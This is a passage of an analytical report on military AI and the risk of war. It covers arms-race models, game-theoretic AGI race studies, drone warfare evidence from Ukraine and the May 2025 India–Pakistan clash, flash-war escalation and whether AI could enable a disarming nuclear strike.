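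The race settles if mn is greater than ab. To see why, suppose the second state acquires one extra unit of arms. The first state will eventually want a/m more units, and the second will want b/n more for each of those. One round of replies thus turns one extra unit into ab/mn units. If that is less than 1, each round is smaller than the last and the build-up ends, but if it is more than 1, each round is larger.

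If the reaction rates a and b are both 0.9, and m and n are both 1, then ab is 0.81. Because this is less than 1, arms levels stabilise. If g and h are both 10, they stabilise at 100 units for each state. But if each side overestimates the other's arms by 20 per cent, the effective reaction rates rise to 1.08. Their product is then about 1.17, so arms levels grow without limit, even though neither state has become more hostile or found its arms easier to pay for.

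| Estimates of the rival's arms | Effective reaction rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.9 and 0.9 | Settles at 100 each |
| Both 10 per cent too high | 0.99 and 0.99 | Settles at 1,000 each |
| One 20 per cent too high, one correct | 1.08 and 0.9 | Settles at about 740 and 680 |
| Both 20 per cent too high | 1.08 and 1.08 | Never settles |

In the third row, the state with correct estimates ends up with almost seven times as many arms as it would otherwise have had, because it is responding to real weapons that its rival bought out of exaggerated fear. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts a similar case, in which American experts who believed in the missile gap called for a rush to build long-range missiles.

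Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Governments sometimes do stop to think, and treaty talks or lack of money can end a race that would go on forever under the equations. Jervis finds that the theory works well for the years before 1914, when defence budgets were high and rose sharply in response to increases on the other side. It works less well for the Cold War, partly because American and Soviet budgets each tended to follow that country's own budget from the previous year. The equations also treat arms as a single quantity that each side can estimate, but for military AI even a good estimate could be off by 20 per cent.

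### When racing is the rational choice

Even governments that think carefully may race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when this happens with AGI in a RAND study, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between cautious and accelerated development. F is the value of reaching AGI first, and S is the value of coming second. A cautious country has a chance w, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the system.

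The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − w)(F − S) > c

Each country then does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were cautious. The left side is the amount a country adds to its expected prize by accelerating against a cautious rival. With F = 100, S = 20 and w = 0.2, it equals 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table gives the payoffs for a shared cost below 24 (10) and one above it (40).

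| Choices | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates, one is cautious | 74 and 26 | 44 and −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

At a cost of 10, a country does better by accelerating, whether its rival is cautious (74 versus 60) or accelerating (50 versus 26). At a cost of 40, it does better by being cautious if it expects its rival to be cautious (60 versus 44), but by accelerating if it expects its rival to accelerate (20 versus −4). Restraint is then possible, but each country needs good evidence that the other is holding back.

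Beliefs about a lead affect both sides of the inequality. F − S is larger when officials think the winner will dominate the loser, and c is smaller when they dismiss the dangers. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments share the same beliefs, that one of them will certainly reach AGI, and that accelerating is always riskier. They acknowledge that changing such assumptions could change the result.

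The race to develop autonomous weapons has no finish line, so a version of the model in which countries choose repeatedly is more relevant. AGI might arrive in any round, and each country benefits from its technology in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and cautious development brings large benefits until it does. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but the threat works only if it can detect cheating, which it often could not do with weapons software.

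Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a bleaker result. In its basic model, the United States and China sabotage each other's projects, although cooperation would give both countries the fastest economic growth. Repeated rounds make competition worse, as does the possibility of "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. Both studies derive their results from payoffs the researchers chose, so they can show which beliefs would lead to a race but not which beliefs governments hold.

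### Whether arms races lead to war

Wallace studied 99 disputes between states. He multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth before each dispute and counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82 per cent) ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent).

Critics doubted both Wallace's index and his sample. The index multiplied the two states' rates of arms growth, so it could be high when only one side was arming quickly. Growth of 30 and 5 per cent gives 150, for example, while growth of 12 per cent on both sides gives 144. Wallace also counted pairs of states, so each world war entered his sample as several independent wars. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, revised the coding and the index and examined disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. He found war after 3 of 13 arms races (23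 per cent) and in 9 of 73 other disputes (12 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried to settle the matter by combining different measures of arms races with different sets of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link between arming and war in every combination, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. Her work suggests the link is real, though Wallace's figures greatly exaggerate it.

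Even a real link doesn't show that arms races cause wars, because governments also arm when they expect a war. Suppose 40 disputes involve bitter rivals and 160 involve states with milder quarrels (the numbers are invented). Half of the bitter disputes and one in twenty of the milder ones end in war, whether or not the states arm. If 30 of the bitter disputes and 20 of the milder ones follow an arms race, 16 of those 50 will end in war (32 per cent), compared with 12 of the other 150 (8 per cent). War would be four times as common after an arms race, even though arming had no effect on the risk.

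Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked for research that could separate a direct effect of arms races on war from an indirect or spurious one. Later work by Rider, Findley and Diehl found arms races most dangerous between long-standing rivals. This could mean that an arms race makes a rivalry worse, or that a bad rivalry produces both the arms race and the war. Either way, a rapid build-up by the United States and China would be a bad sign, but these statistics cannot show that stopping it would make war less likely.

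Some theorists think that certain arms races promote peace. Intriligator and Brito argued that building up weapons can lead to mutual deterrence and that disarming can lead to war. Schelling similarly thought that larger missile forces were harder to destroy in a first strike. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a critique of Intriligator and Brito's model, traces their result to questionable assumptions about when a state would launch a nuclear attack and what nuclear war would be like. Even if they are right about nuclear missiles, their argument applies much less clearly to drones with conventional explosives.

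### What the main competitors have built

The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* reports that the Pentagon released an "AI First" strategy in January 2026 and that American forces already use the Maven Smart System, which helps them find targets, in the Persian Gulf. The Pentagon has been slower to field autonomous weapons. In August 2023 it promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years under a programme called Replicator, but when the deadline arrived, press reports put the number at hundreds. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and uncrewed systems, about 1.4 per cent of the total. For 2027 it requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, nearly all of it dependent on separate legislation. President Trump has also said he is creating an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force. The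 2027 request and the AI Force are plans, so they are weak evidence of what American forces could use today.

China publishes no budget for military AI. It displayed large uncrewed aircraft and submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but observers cannot tell from a parade how many of them work. Its official defence budget has been growing by about 7 per cent a year. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, put Chinese military spending at just under 2 per cent of national output, compared with roughly 15 to 17 per cent in the Soviet Union. China could therefore afford to spend much more on an arms race than it does now.

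Russia and Ukraine have built far more drones than either. President Putin said Russia produced more than 1.5 million in 2024. Ukraine's defence ministry bought a similar number of small first-person-view drones that year and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Pilots steer most of these drones by remote control, so the totals are not counts of autonomous weapons. Russia's Lancet attack drones, however, carry Nvidia computer modules that recognise targets in the last part of the flight. A Ukrainian program called Avengers scans drone footage and, according to a deputy defence minister in 2024, flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. As of August 2026, neither side had fielded fully autonomous swarms, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*.

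### Whether "race" is the right word

Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition", won by whoever makes the best use of technology available to both sides. He considers "security dilemma" a better description than "arms race".

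His argument from spending is weaker now than it was in 2021. If Congress approved the 2027 request, American spending on autonomous weapons would grow many times faster than Wallace's threshold. But Wallace's definition requires both sides' spending to grow abnormally fast in response to each other, and nobody outside China can tell whether its spending on autonomy is growing that way. China's total budget is growing more slowly than the threshold. Russia and Ukraine are certainly trying to out-produce each other, but they are already at war, so their build-up isn't a peacetime race that might lead to war. The word "race" may soon fit autonomous weapons, but it does not yet fit military AI as a whole.

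The word "race" matters because officials who believe they are in one take more risks. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race in which speed wins, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Scharre gives the earlier example of the American V-22 aircraft, whose developers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. A rushed autonomous weapon could likewise kill its own side's soldiers, or fire on a rival's forces during a crisis.

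### Smaller wars as testing grounds

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang argue that smaller wars, besides showing how military AI performs, could make war between great powers more likely by speeding up the development and spread of military AI, which intensifies arms racing between those powers.

They call the evidence for the first step strong. The war in Ukraine has cut development cycles from years to months, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have formed a network to trade lessons and parts. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Russia uses Iranian designs in Ukraine, and Iran applies the lessons to weapons it later gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

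Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang call the second step, from arms race to war, contested. Racing could make war more likely if governments think that AI favours the attacker or if it leaves them less time to decide in a crisis, and the United States and China are already rivals. But the war in Ukraine may be evidence that drones favour the defence, which would make war less attractive. Much of the spending on autonomous weapons may also be ordinary modernisation that would have happened without any war to learn from. They judge the added risk of great-power war plausible but uncertain, and possibly modest.

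Their caution seems justified, because generals can draw opposite lessons from the same battle. After watching drones destroy an armoured column, one general may feel safer because he concludes that an invasion of his own country would fail, while another may conclude that whoever has the most drones will win, and ask for many more.

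## What autonomy adds: speed, numbers and fewer soldiers at risk

Tanks, bombers and missiles all tempted their owners and frightened their rivals when they were new. Autonomous weapons need separate attention only if autonomy adds to these effects. An article in The National Interest argues that autonomous weapons on alert in their bases give a rival no more reason to strike first than similar weapons under human control would. Any difference must come from what they can do once their owner activates them.

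*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that autonomous weapons, unlike remotely piloted drones, could work without human operators and despite jamming. They would also react faster. Autonomy therefore mainly adds speed and numbers. Remotely piloted drones already keep soldiers out of danger, but autonomy could extend that protection to places where jamming makes remote control impossible.

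### Fights that start before anyone can intervene

Altmann and Sauer imagine two rivals in a severe crisis with swarms deployed close to each other. A human supervisor may need minutes to think. If an attack could destroy the swarm sooner, its owner has to let the software respond alone. The software then has a fraction of a second to determine whether a flash comes from a rocket or sunlight, and whether to evade or fire back. If it fires by mistake, the other swarm comes under real attack and returns fire.

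During the Cold War, an accidentally loaded training tape and sunlight reflected off clouds both set off warnings of nuclear attack. People had time to check, and they found the errors. Altmann and Sauer fear that armed forces will give up this safeguard to gain speed.

Testing can't remove the danger, because neither state can practise against the other's secret software. Two programs that each work as intended may still produce an absurd result together. Altmann and Sauer cite two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million in 2011. One program repeatedly set its price at about 0.998 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by roughly 27 per cent, so about 52 rounds would take a $100 book to that price.

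Their other example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Regulators later found that a large automated sale of futures contracts had hit the market when traders were already nervous. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and sold them on to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, although their combined holdings grew by only about 200. An automatic safeguard, known as a circuit breaker, then stopped trading in these futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

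An exchange can use a circuit breaker to suspend trading because every trader has accepted its rules, but, as Altmann and Sauer acknowledge, no authority stands above states to impose a similar pause in war. In his interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre warns of "flash wars" in which nobody can call a timeout. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of the strangest trades after the crash. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that market crashes affect only money, while autonomous weapons could kill people before anyone intervened.

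In other respects the comparison makes war look more dangerous than it is. Trading programs deal with each other all day, and their orders arrive almost instantly, but drones have to fly to their targets. At 150 kilometres an hour, a drone 500 metres from its target arrives in 12 seconds, while one 100 kilometres away needs 40 minutes, longer than many nuclear missiles. The danger therefore depends heavily on how close together the swarms are, and states can keep them apart. After a mistaken clash between machines, governments would still have to decide whether to go on fighting, though perhaps in a hurry and without knowing who had fired first.

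Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that this kind of escalation requires autonomous weapons on both sides. In a 2004 passage quoted in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Altmann wrote that such weapons would create strong pressures for fast attack "if both opponents have got them". If only one side has them, no opposing program reacts at the same speed. A runaway exchange is therefore a danger mostly between states that are fairly evenly matched. A large lead would reduce that danger but not the temptation to launch a surprise attack, which may be greatest against a victim with no swarms of its own.

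Neither Russia nor Ukraine had fielded fully autonomous swarms by August 2026, so nobody has yet seen two such swarms fight each other. The argument that flash wars could happen still rests on reasoning and on accidents in civilian life.

### The fear of losing quickly

Speed could also cause a war even if every machine works properly. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz examined how faster operations and weaker human control would affect arms races and deterrence. A state that expects to fight at machine speed may fear losing before its leaders can decide what to do, which gives it a reason to strike first. Speed lowers the striking threshold by increasing the loss from being attacked first, so a smaller fear of attack is enough to make a government strike.

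Michael Byrnes, quoted in The National Interest, claimed that a single autonomous fighter with enough fuel and a few hundred rounds could destroy an entire fleet of manned aircraft. The claim may well be wrong, but an air force that believed it would be very reluctant to let its rival attack first.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, applied the same worry to nuclear-armed states, which might escalate early if they feared losing a conventional war quickly. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz points out that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat and for decisions under great time pressure, so a faster defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. He adds that faster detection of a missile launch could give leaders more time to think. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article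 in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, also argues that AI is unlikely to transform strategy by itself, but is likely to add to the time pressure that existing advanced weapons create.

Leaders also want to keep control over escalation, which discourages them from delegating decisions to machines. According to Horowitz, the difficulty of proving AI reliable in critical systems is a major obstacle to its adoption by the American armed forces. Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous swarm might destroy its own side's forces faster than anyone could stop it.

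This caution might not survive competition. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only "in things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber warfare. He conceded that the country might have to reconsider if a rival were more willing to delegate. CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, reports that Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans speak of "hyperwar". CNAS warns that people might then lose control over escalation and find it much harder to end a war.

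The war in Ukraine provides some evidence of why armies delegate tasks to software. Both sides use software to guide drones through the last part of their flight, mainly because jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and much less because pilots react too slowly. Both also keep pilots in control despite jamming by connecting drones to their operators with many kilometres of thin optical fibre. So far, armies at war have delegated narrow tasks that they could not do otherwise, which is very different from delegating the decision to start fighting.

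### Why large numbers might favour the attacker

A defence that can stop only so many drones at once may fail suddenly as the attack grows. If it can stop 80, then 20 get through in an attack by 100 drones and 120 get through in an attack by 200. Doubling the attack lets six times as many through. Altmann and Sauer add that a swarm can attack from many directions at once and keep working after heavy losses. In a test in October 2016, three American fighter aircraft released a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones, which flew in formation and made decisions collectively. Altmann and Sauer expected manufacturers to 3D-print such drones in large batches.

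Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, explains the "mass effect" of cheap drones partly through equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. When every weapon can aim at any enemy weapon, a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. If two equally good forces of sizes A and B fight to the end and A is larger, the winner has this many weapons left:

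√(A² − B²)

Two swarms of 1,000 drones would wipe each other out. But if one side destroys 300 of the other's drones on the ground in a surprise attack, it wins the battle that follows with about 714 drones left (√(1,000² − 700²)). Real battles are much messier, and the advantage disappears if the defender has spread its drones out or hidden them. Still, the equation shows why two large swarms within reach of each other could make both owners nervous.

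The clearest example of a cheap surprise attack came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine launched 117 drones, by its own count, from trucks smuggled close to air bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and about 10 of those destroyed. Many of the aircraft were bombers parked in the open. Even by the American estimate, the damage was worth far more than the drones, which cost a few thousand dollars each.

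### Why they might favour the defender

A defender can use large numbers too. In the example with 200 drones, a defender with enough cheap interceptors to stop 190 would let only 10 through. Ukraine's air force said that Russia sent 810 drones against the country on the night of 7 September 2025, and that it stopped 747 of them, or 92 per cent. The rest, along with several missiles, killed people and damaged buildings. Attacks on this scale have done Ukraine great harm, but they haven't disarmed it or forced it to surrender.

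Drones inflict heavy losses on massed ground attacks, and Russia captured less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025. Mines, artillery and fortifications also slowed its advance, so the small gain cannot be attributed to drones alone. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that cheap drones make conquest easy.

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) give a broader reason for doubt in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They argue that air warfare has been a contest between hiding and finding since at least the 1960s. Aircraft try to avoid enemy sensors, air defences try to detect aircraft without revealing their own position, and whoever does this badly suffers heavy losses. Drones are part of this contest. They are vulnerable to jamming and air defences, and they need skilled crews and expensive supporting equipment, so they don't erase the advantage of stronger armed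 forces. Ground troops can also hide from them.

Calcara and colleagues tested this on the fighting in western Libya in 2019 and 2020, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. They found that air defences, electronic warfare and the skill of the people involved mattered more than many commentators had allowed when they credited drones with deciding these conflicts. They conclude that an outside power can restore the balance in a drone-dominated war by giving its ally air defences and trained personnel. Four of them extended the argument in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology*, written five months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By then, air defences there had again shown how vulnerable large drones are.

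Their study covers only large drones that fly at medium altitude for many hours, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish TB2. Vulnerability is a much weaker objection to small, disposable drones. Losing most of its Reapers in a week would be a disaster for an air force, but an army may be satisfied to lose nine out of ten $500 drones if the tenth destroys a tank. The contest between hiding and finding still describes small drones well. Jamming led to drones guided by optical fibre or automatic systems, and armies have responded with nets over roads and interceptor drones. Davis compares this to the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's story, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. He also expects production to accelerate, since armies find more uses for drones as prices fall.

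Much of the disagreement about whether drones favour attack or defence arises because the exposed side differs between operations. Cheap drones are effective against whatever stands or moves in the open. In a land invasion that is usually the attacker's columns, so drones help the defender. In a surprise attack on an airfield it is the defender's parked aircraft, as it was in Egypt in June 1967. Drones could therefore make it harder to conquer a country but more rewarding to strike first at its most valuable equipment. A government that notices only the second effect might start a war with a very successful first strike and then be unable to advance.

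### When war costs fewer soldiers

Keeping soldiers out of danger is good in itself, but it can make a peaceful settlement harder to reach by lowering the costs of war. In the earlier bargaining examples, no settlement was possible once state A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeded state B's estimate of that chance by more than their combined costs of war. If both states' costs halve, half as much disagreement is enough to rule out a settlement. The table uses invented numbers to show this case and two variations.

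| Change | A's cost | B's cost | Disagreement that rules out a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | More than 0.4 |
| Both replace soldiers with machines | 0.1 | 0.1 | More than 0.2 |
| Only A does | 0.1 | 0.2 | More than 0.3 |
| Only A does, and its machines do B more harm | 0.1 | 0.3 | More than 0.4 |

In the last row, the room for disagreement is the same as at the start because A's losses fall by as much as B's rise. A would demand more than before, and B would concede more. If both states agree on who would win, a settlement exists even when they expect to lose very little by fighting. Low expected losses are most dangerous when governments also misjudge each other's strength, as they may easily do with military AI.

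Saving soldiers' lives would not by itself halve the cost of war, because war also destroys equipment, interrupts trade and provokes retaliation. If military deaths made up a quarter of A's cost of 0.2, preventing all of them would reduce that cost only to 0.15. But leaders may give those deaths extra weight because voters give them extra weight.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that this political effect will make wars more frequent. A strong state could attack a weak one with little opposition at home, while equal rivals would fight more small conflicts, any of which might escalate. The victims of a machine army might turn to terrorism or assassination because they could no longer deter the attacker by killing its soldiers. Better technology doesn't solve this problem, even if it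 reduces civilian deaths, because more capable machines let their owner risk fewer soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore want armies to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield.

The use of remotely piloted drones gives this argument some support. Between 2004 and 2018, the United States carried out about 400 drone strikes in Pakistan, where a long ground campaign would have been politically very difficult. But those strikes targeted militant groups, and Pakistan's government at times privately accepted them, so they provide little evidence of whether the United States would attack a state that could hit back hard. Altmann and Sauer themselves note that a cheap weapon is not necessarily more likely to be used.

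Weapons that reduce the casualties and expense of fighting can also strengthen deterrence. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that they may help a state convince an opponent that it will carry out its threats. A government that would hesitate to risk pilots for a distant ally might readily send drones, and an attacker who knows this has more reason to expect a response.

Another argument for machines is that losing one gives a government less reason to retaliate. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes, then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump would have found it much harder to hold back if the aircraft had carried a crew and they had died.

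States that use machines instead of soldiers may have less reason to escalate each incident but use force more often, so the overall risk of war may not fall. Suppose two rivals have two incidents a year involving manned aircraft, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to war. The yearly risk is just under 10 per cent. If drones replaced the aircraft and the chance fell to 1 per cent per incident, ten incidents a year would produce about the same risk, and twenty would produce about 18 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures. Losing a drone may also give its owner less reason to escalate than losing a pilot, but if the drone kills people on the other side, their government has as much reason to retaliate as if a pilot had dropped the bomb.

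### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, used drones against each other on a large scale for the first time in May 2025. The fighting followed an attack on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and Pakistan shot down some Indian aircraft. India later admitted losing aircraft but did not say how many.

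Both sides then sent large numbers of drones across the border. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones to 36 places in a single night, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones, including Israeli-made Harops, which circle over an area and then dive into a target. Both governments had reason to exaggerate. On 10 May, India hit Pakistani air bases with missiles, Pakistan attacked Indian bases, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire.

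The people in charge kept control of the fighting. It lasted four days, governments chose the main steps, and senior officers arranged the ceasefire by telephone. But this is little evidence for or against Altmann and Sauer's scenario, because people piloted many of the drones or set their routes in advance, and no two autonomous swarms faced each other. Observers worried most about the speed of the missiles, which could cross the border within minutes.

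Large numbers of drones did not decide the outcome either. If India's count is right, Pakistan sent only about ten drones to each place, too few to overwhelm a strong air defence. Indian officials suspected that Pakistan sent them partly to make the defences reveal themselves. India said its own drones had knocked out an air defence system at Lahore. Missiles appear to have done most of the serious damage to air bases.

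The evidence on fewer soldiers at risk is mixed. India began with manned aircraft and missiles, so it did not need drones to make force politically possible. After the air battle, drones let both countries keep striking without risking more pilots, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues would expect. Losing drones does not seem to have provoked either side by itself, but two days of drone attacks did not satisfy either side or prevent the missile strikes that followed. Drones may have delayed those strikes by giving both governments a milder way to respond, or they may have helped bring the strikes about.

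A pilot's capture can worsen a crisis, but his release can help ease it. In February 2019, Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. India reportedly threatened missile strikes while Pakistan held him. Pakistan released him two days after his capture, and the crisis eased. Losing a drone would have angered India less, but Pakistan would have had no prisoner to return.

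## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 ended with both nuclear arsenals intact. A lead in military AI would matter far more if it let one state destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them. Strategists use the term counterforce for attacks on an enemy's weapons, especially its nuclear forces. A counterforce attack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate is a disarming strike.

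### Finding, tracking, reaching and destroying

To disarm a rival, an attacker has to find the rival's nuclear weapons, track those that move, and get a weapon to each one in time to destroy it. It has to destroy nearly all of them at nearly the same moment, because the first explosions would warn the rival to launch whatever was left.

If the attacker succeeds at each of these four steps nine times in ten, it has a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) of destroying a given launcher, so on average 34 of 100 launchers survive. If AI made finding and tracking perfect, 19 would still survive, because the attacker would fail as often as before at the other two steps.

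An attacker that is very likely to destroy any given launcher may still fail to destroy them all. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all 20 launchers in a small force is then 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. With 100 launchers, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent, and on average five survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each.

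### One flaw or one breakthrough

This calculation treats the outcome for each launcher as independent, but an attacker would probably search for all of them with the same satellites and software. The software may find every launcher if they share a feature it can recognise, or miss every one if it classifies a new kind of camouflage as forest. In each row of the table, the attacker's average chance against a launcher is 95 per cent.

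| How the attack can fail | At least one of 20 survives | At least one of 100 survives |
|---|---|---|
| Each launcher is a separate gamble | 64% | 99.4% |
| Success is 99.9% per launcher, but one time in five a shared flaw cuts it to about 75% | 22% | 28% |
| The whole attack is one gamble: 95% of the time it destroys everything, otherwise nothing | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, extra launchers of the same kind do not raise the defender's chance of keeping at least one. Adding a second kind of force, which the attacker has to defeat by a different method, does raise it. If the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of defeating each kind, the chance that at least one kind survives nearly doubles, from 5 per cent to just under 10 per cent.

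The Soviet submarines that the United States secretly tracked came close to a shared failure of this sort, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. But the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, so tracking its submarines did not give the United States the ability to disarm it.

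Even a small chance of retaliation may deter. If the confident attacker's loss from nuclear retaliation in the first deterrence calculation were 10,000 instead of 500, attack would look worthwhile only when the chance of retaliation was below 0.7 per cent. In the last row of the table, that chance is still 5 per cent. Optimists often make this argument about vulnerable arsenals, according to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*.

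The argument is weaker in a crisis, when a government may think that nuclear war is coming anyway. Even a strike that it expects some enemy missiles to survive would then reduce the damage, so by Schelling's rule a sufficiently frightened state may do better to attack.

### Silos and mobile missiles

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was making nuclear forces harder to protect. States had relied on hardened silos, concealment and large numbers. More accurate weapons made silos easier to destroy, better sensors made concealment harder, and cuts after the Cold War left fewer targets to hit.

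The change is clearest for silos, whose positions everyone knows. In a Belfer Center brief based on their article, Lieber and Press estimate that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If two warheads were aimed at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 rate and about two at the 2017 rate. The improvement came mainly from more accurate missile guidance and submarine navigation, so AI contributed little. A silo's owner can still fire its missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive, but to do so it must trust a warning that an attack is under way.

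Mobile missiles are much harder to attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile launchers for weeks. A study for the US Air Force later found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any, because the wrecks could have been decoys or ordinary trucks. Lieber and Press think drones, radar satellites and faster data processing have since made concealment less reliable.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI is well suited to searching for launchers. The United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. AI could learn what launchers look like, partly from pictures of military parades, and narrow the area that analysts have to search. This would also reduce the number of warheads needed to cover that area.

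An attacker that has located a mobile launcher must still hit it. Michael Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the attacker must pass the location to its forces and wait for their weapons to arrive, and the launcher may move in the meantime. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can travel 20 kilometres in half an hour. If it could drive in any direction, it might be anywhere within more than 1,200 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce that area, and constant tracking would help more, but the attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once.

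The owner can also respond cheaply. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention nets over roads, decoys, faster vehicles and movement at night or under cloud, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's. In a crisis, the owner might also disable its rival's satellites to create gaps in coverage, though the rival could take that as the start of a war.

### Submarines

A missile submarine can stay submerged for months. Seawater blocks radar and most other radio waves, so searchers depend mainly on sound, which water distorts and noise from ships drowns out. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

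AI might pick out faint signs of a submarine by combining sonar with magnetic field measurements and satellite images of the sea surface. Fixed sensors could watch the passages that some submarines have to use, and underwater drones could then try to follow them. The US Office of Naval Research has already supported work on ocean data and on training software to outperform people at tracking.

Much of the remaining difficulty has nothing to do with AI. Horowitz notes that underwater drones have little room for batteries and equipment, and that water makes it hard for them to report what they find. Even watching the known passages that British and Chinese submarines use would take a very large number of sensors. A country can also confuse the search with decoys that play recordings of a submarine, or keep its submarines in home waters, where its navy can protect them. Winter-Levy cites the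 analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

An attacker would gain little by destroying almost all of a country's missile submarines, since some submarines can carry as many as 200 warheads each. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable. A country with a few noisy submarines has less reason to be confident that they would survive.

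### Command systems and missile defence

An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. The American system for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. AI could help to locate mobile command posts, but some bunkers do not depend on secrecy because they are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit by a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most uncertain danger, since a delay of even a few minutes would help the attacker.

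Silencing a government might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order the commander to fire. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

Missile defence could intercept a few surviving missiles. If five are launched and the defence has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each, it has a 33 per cent chance of stopping all five. AI could help predict the missiles' paths and tell warheads from decoys. But the software would have to learn from data that the rival has a strong incentive to falsify, and decoys usually cost less than interceptors.

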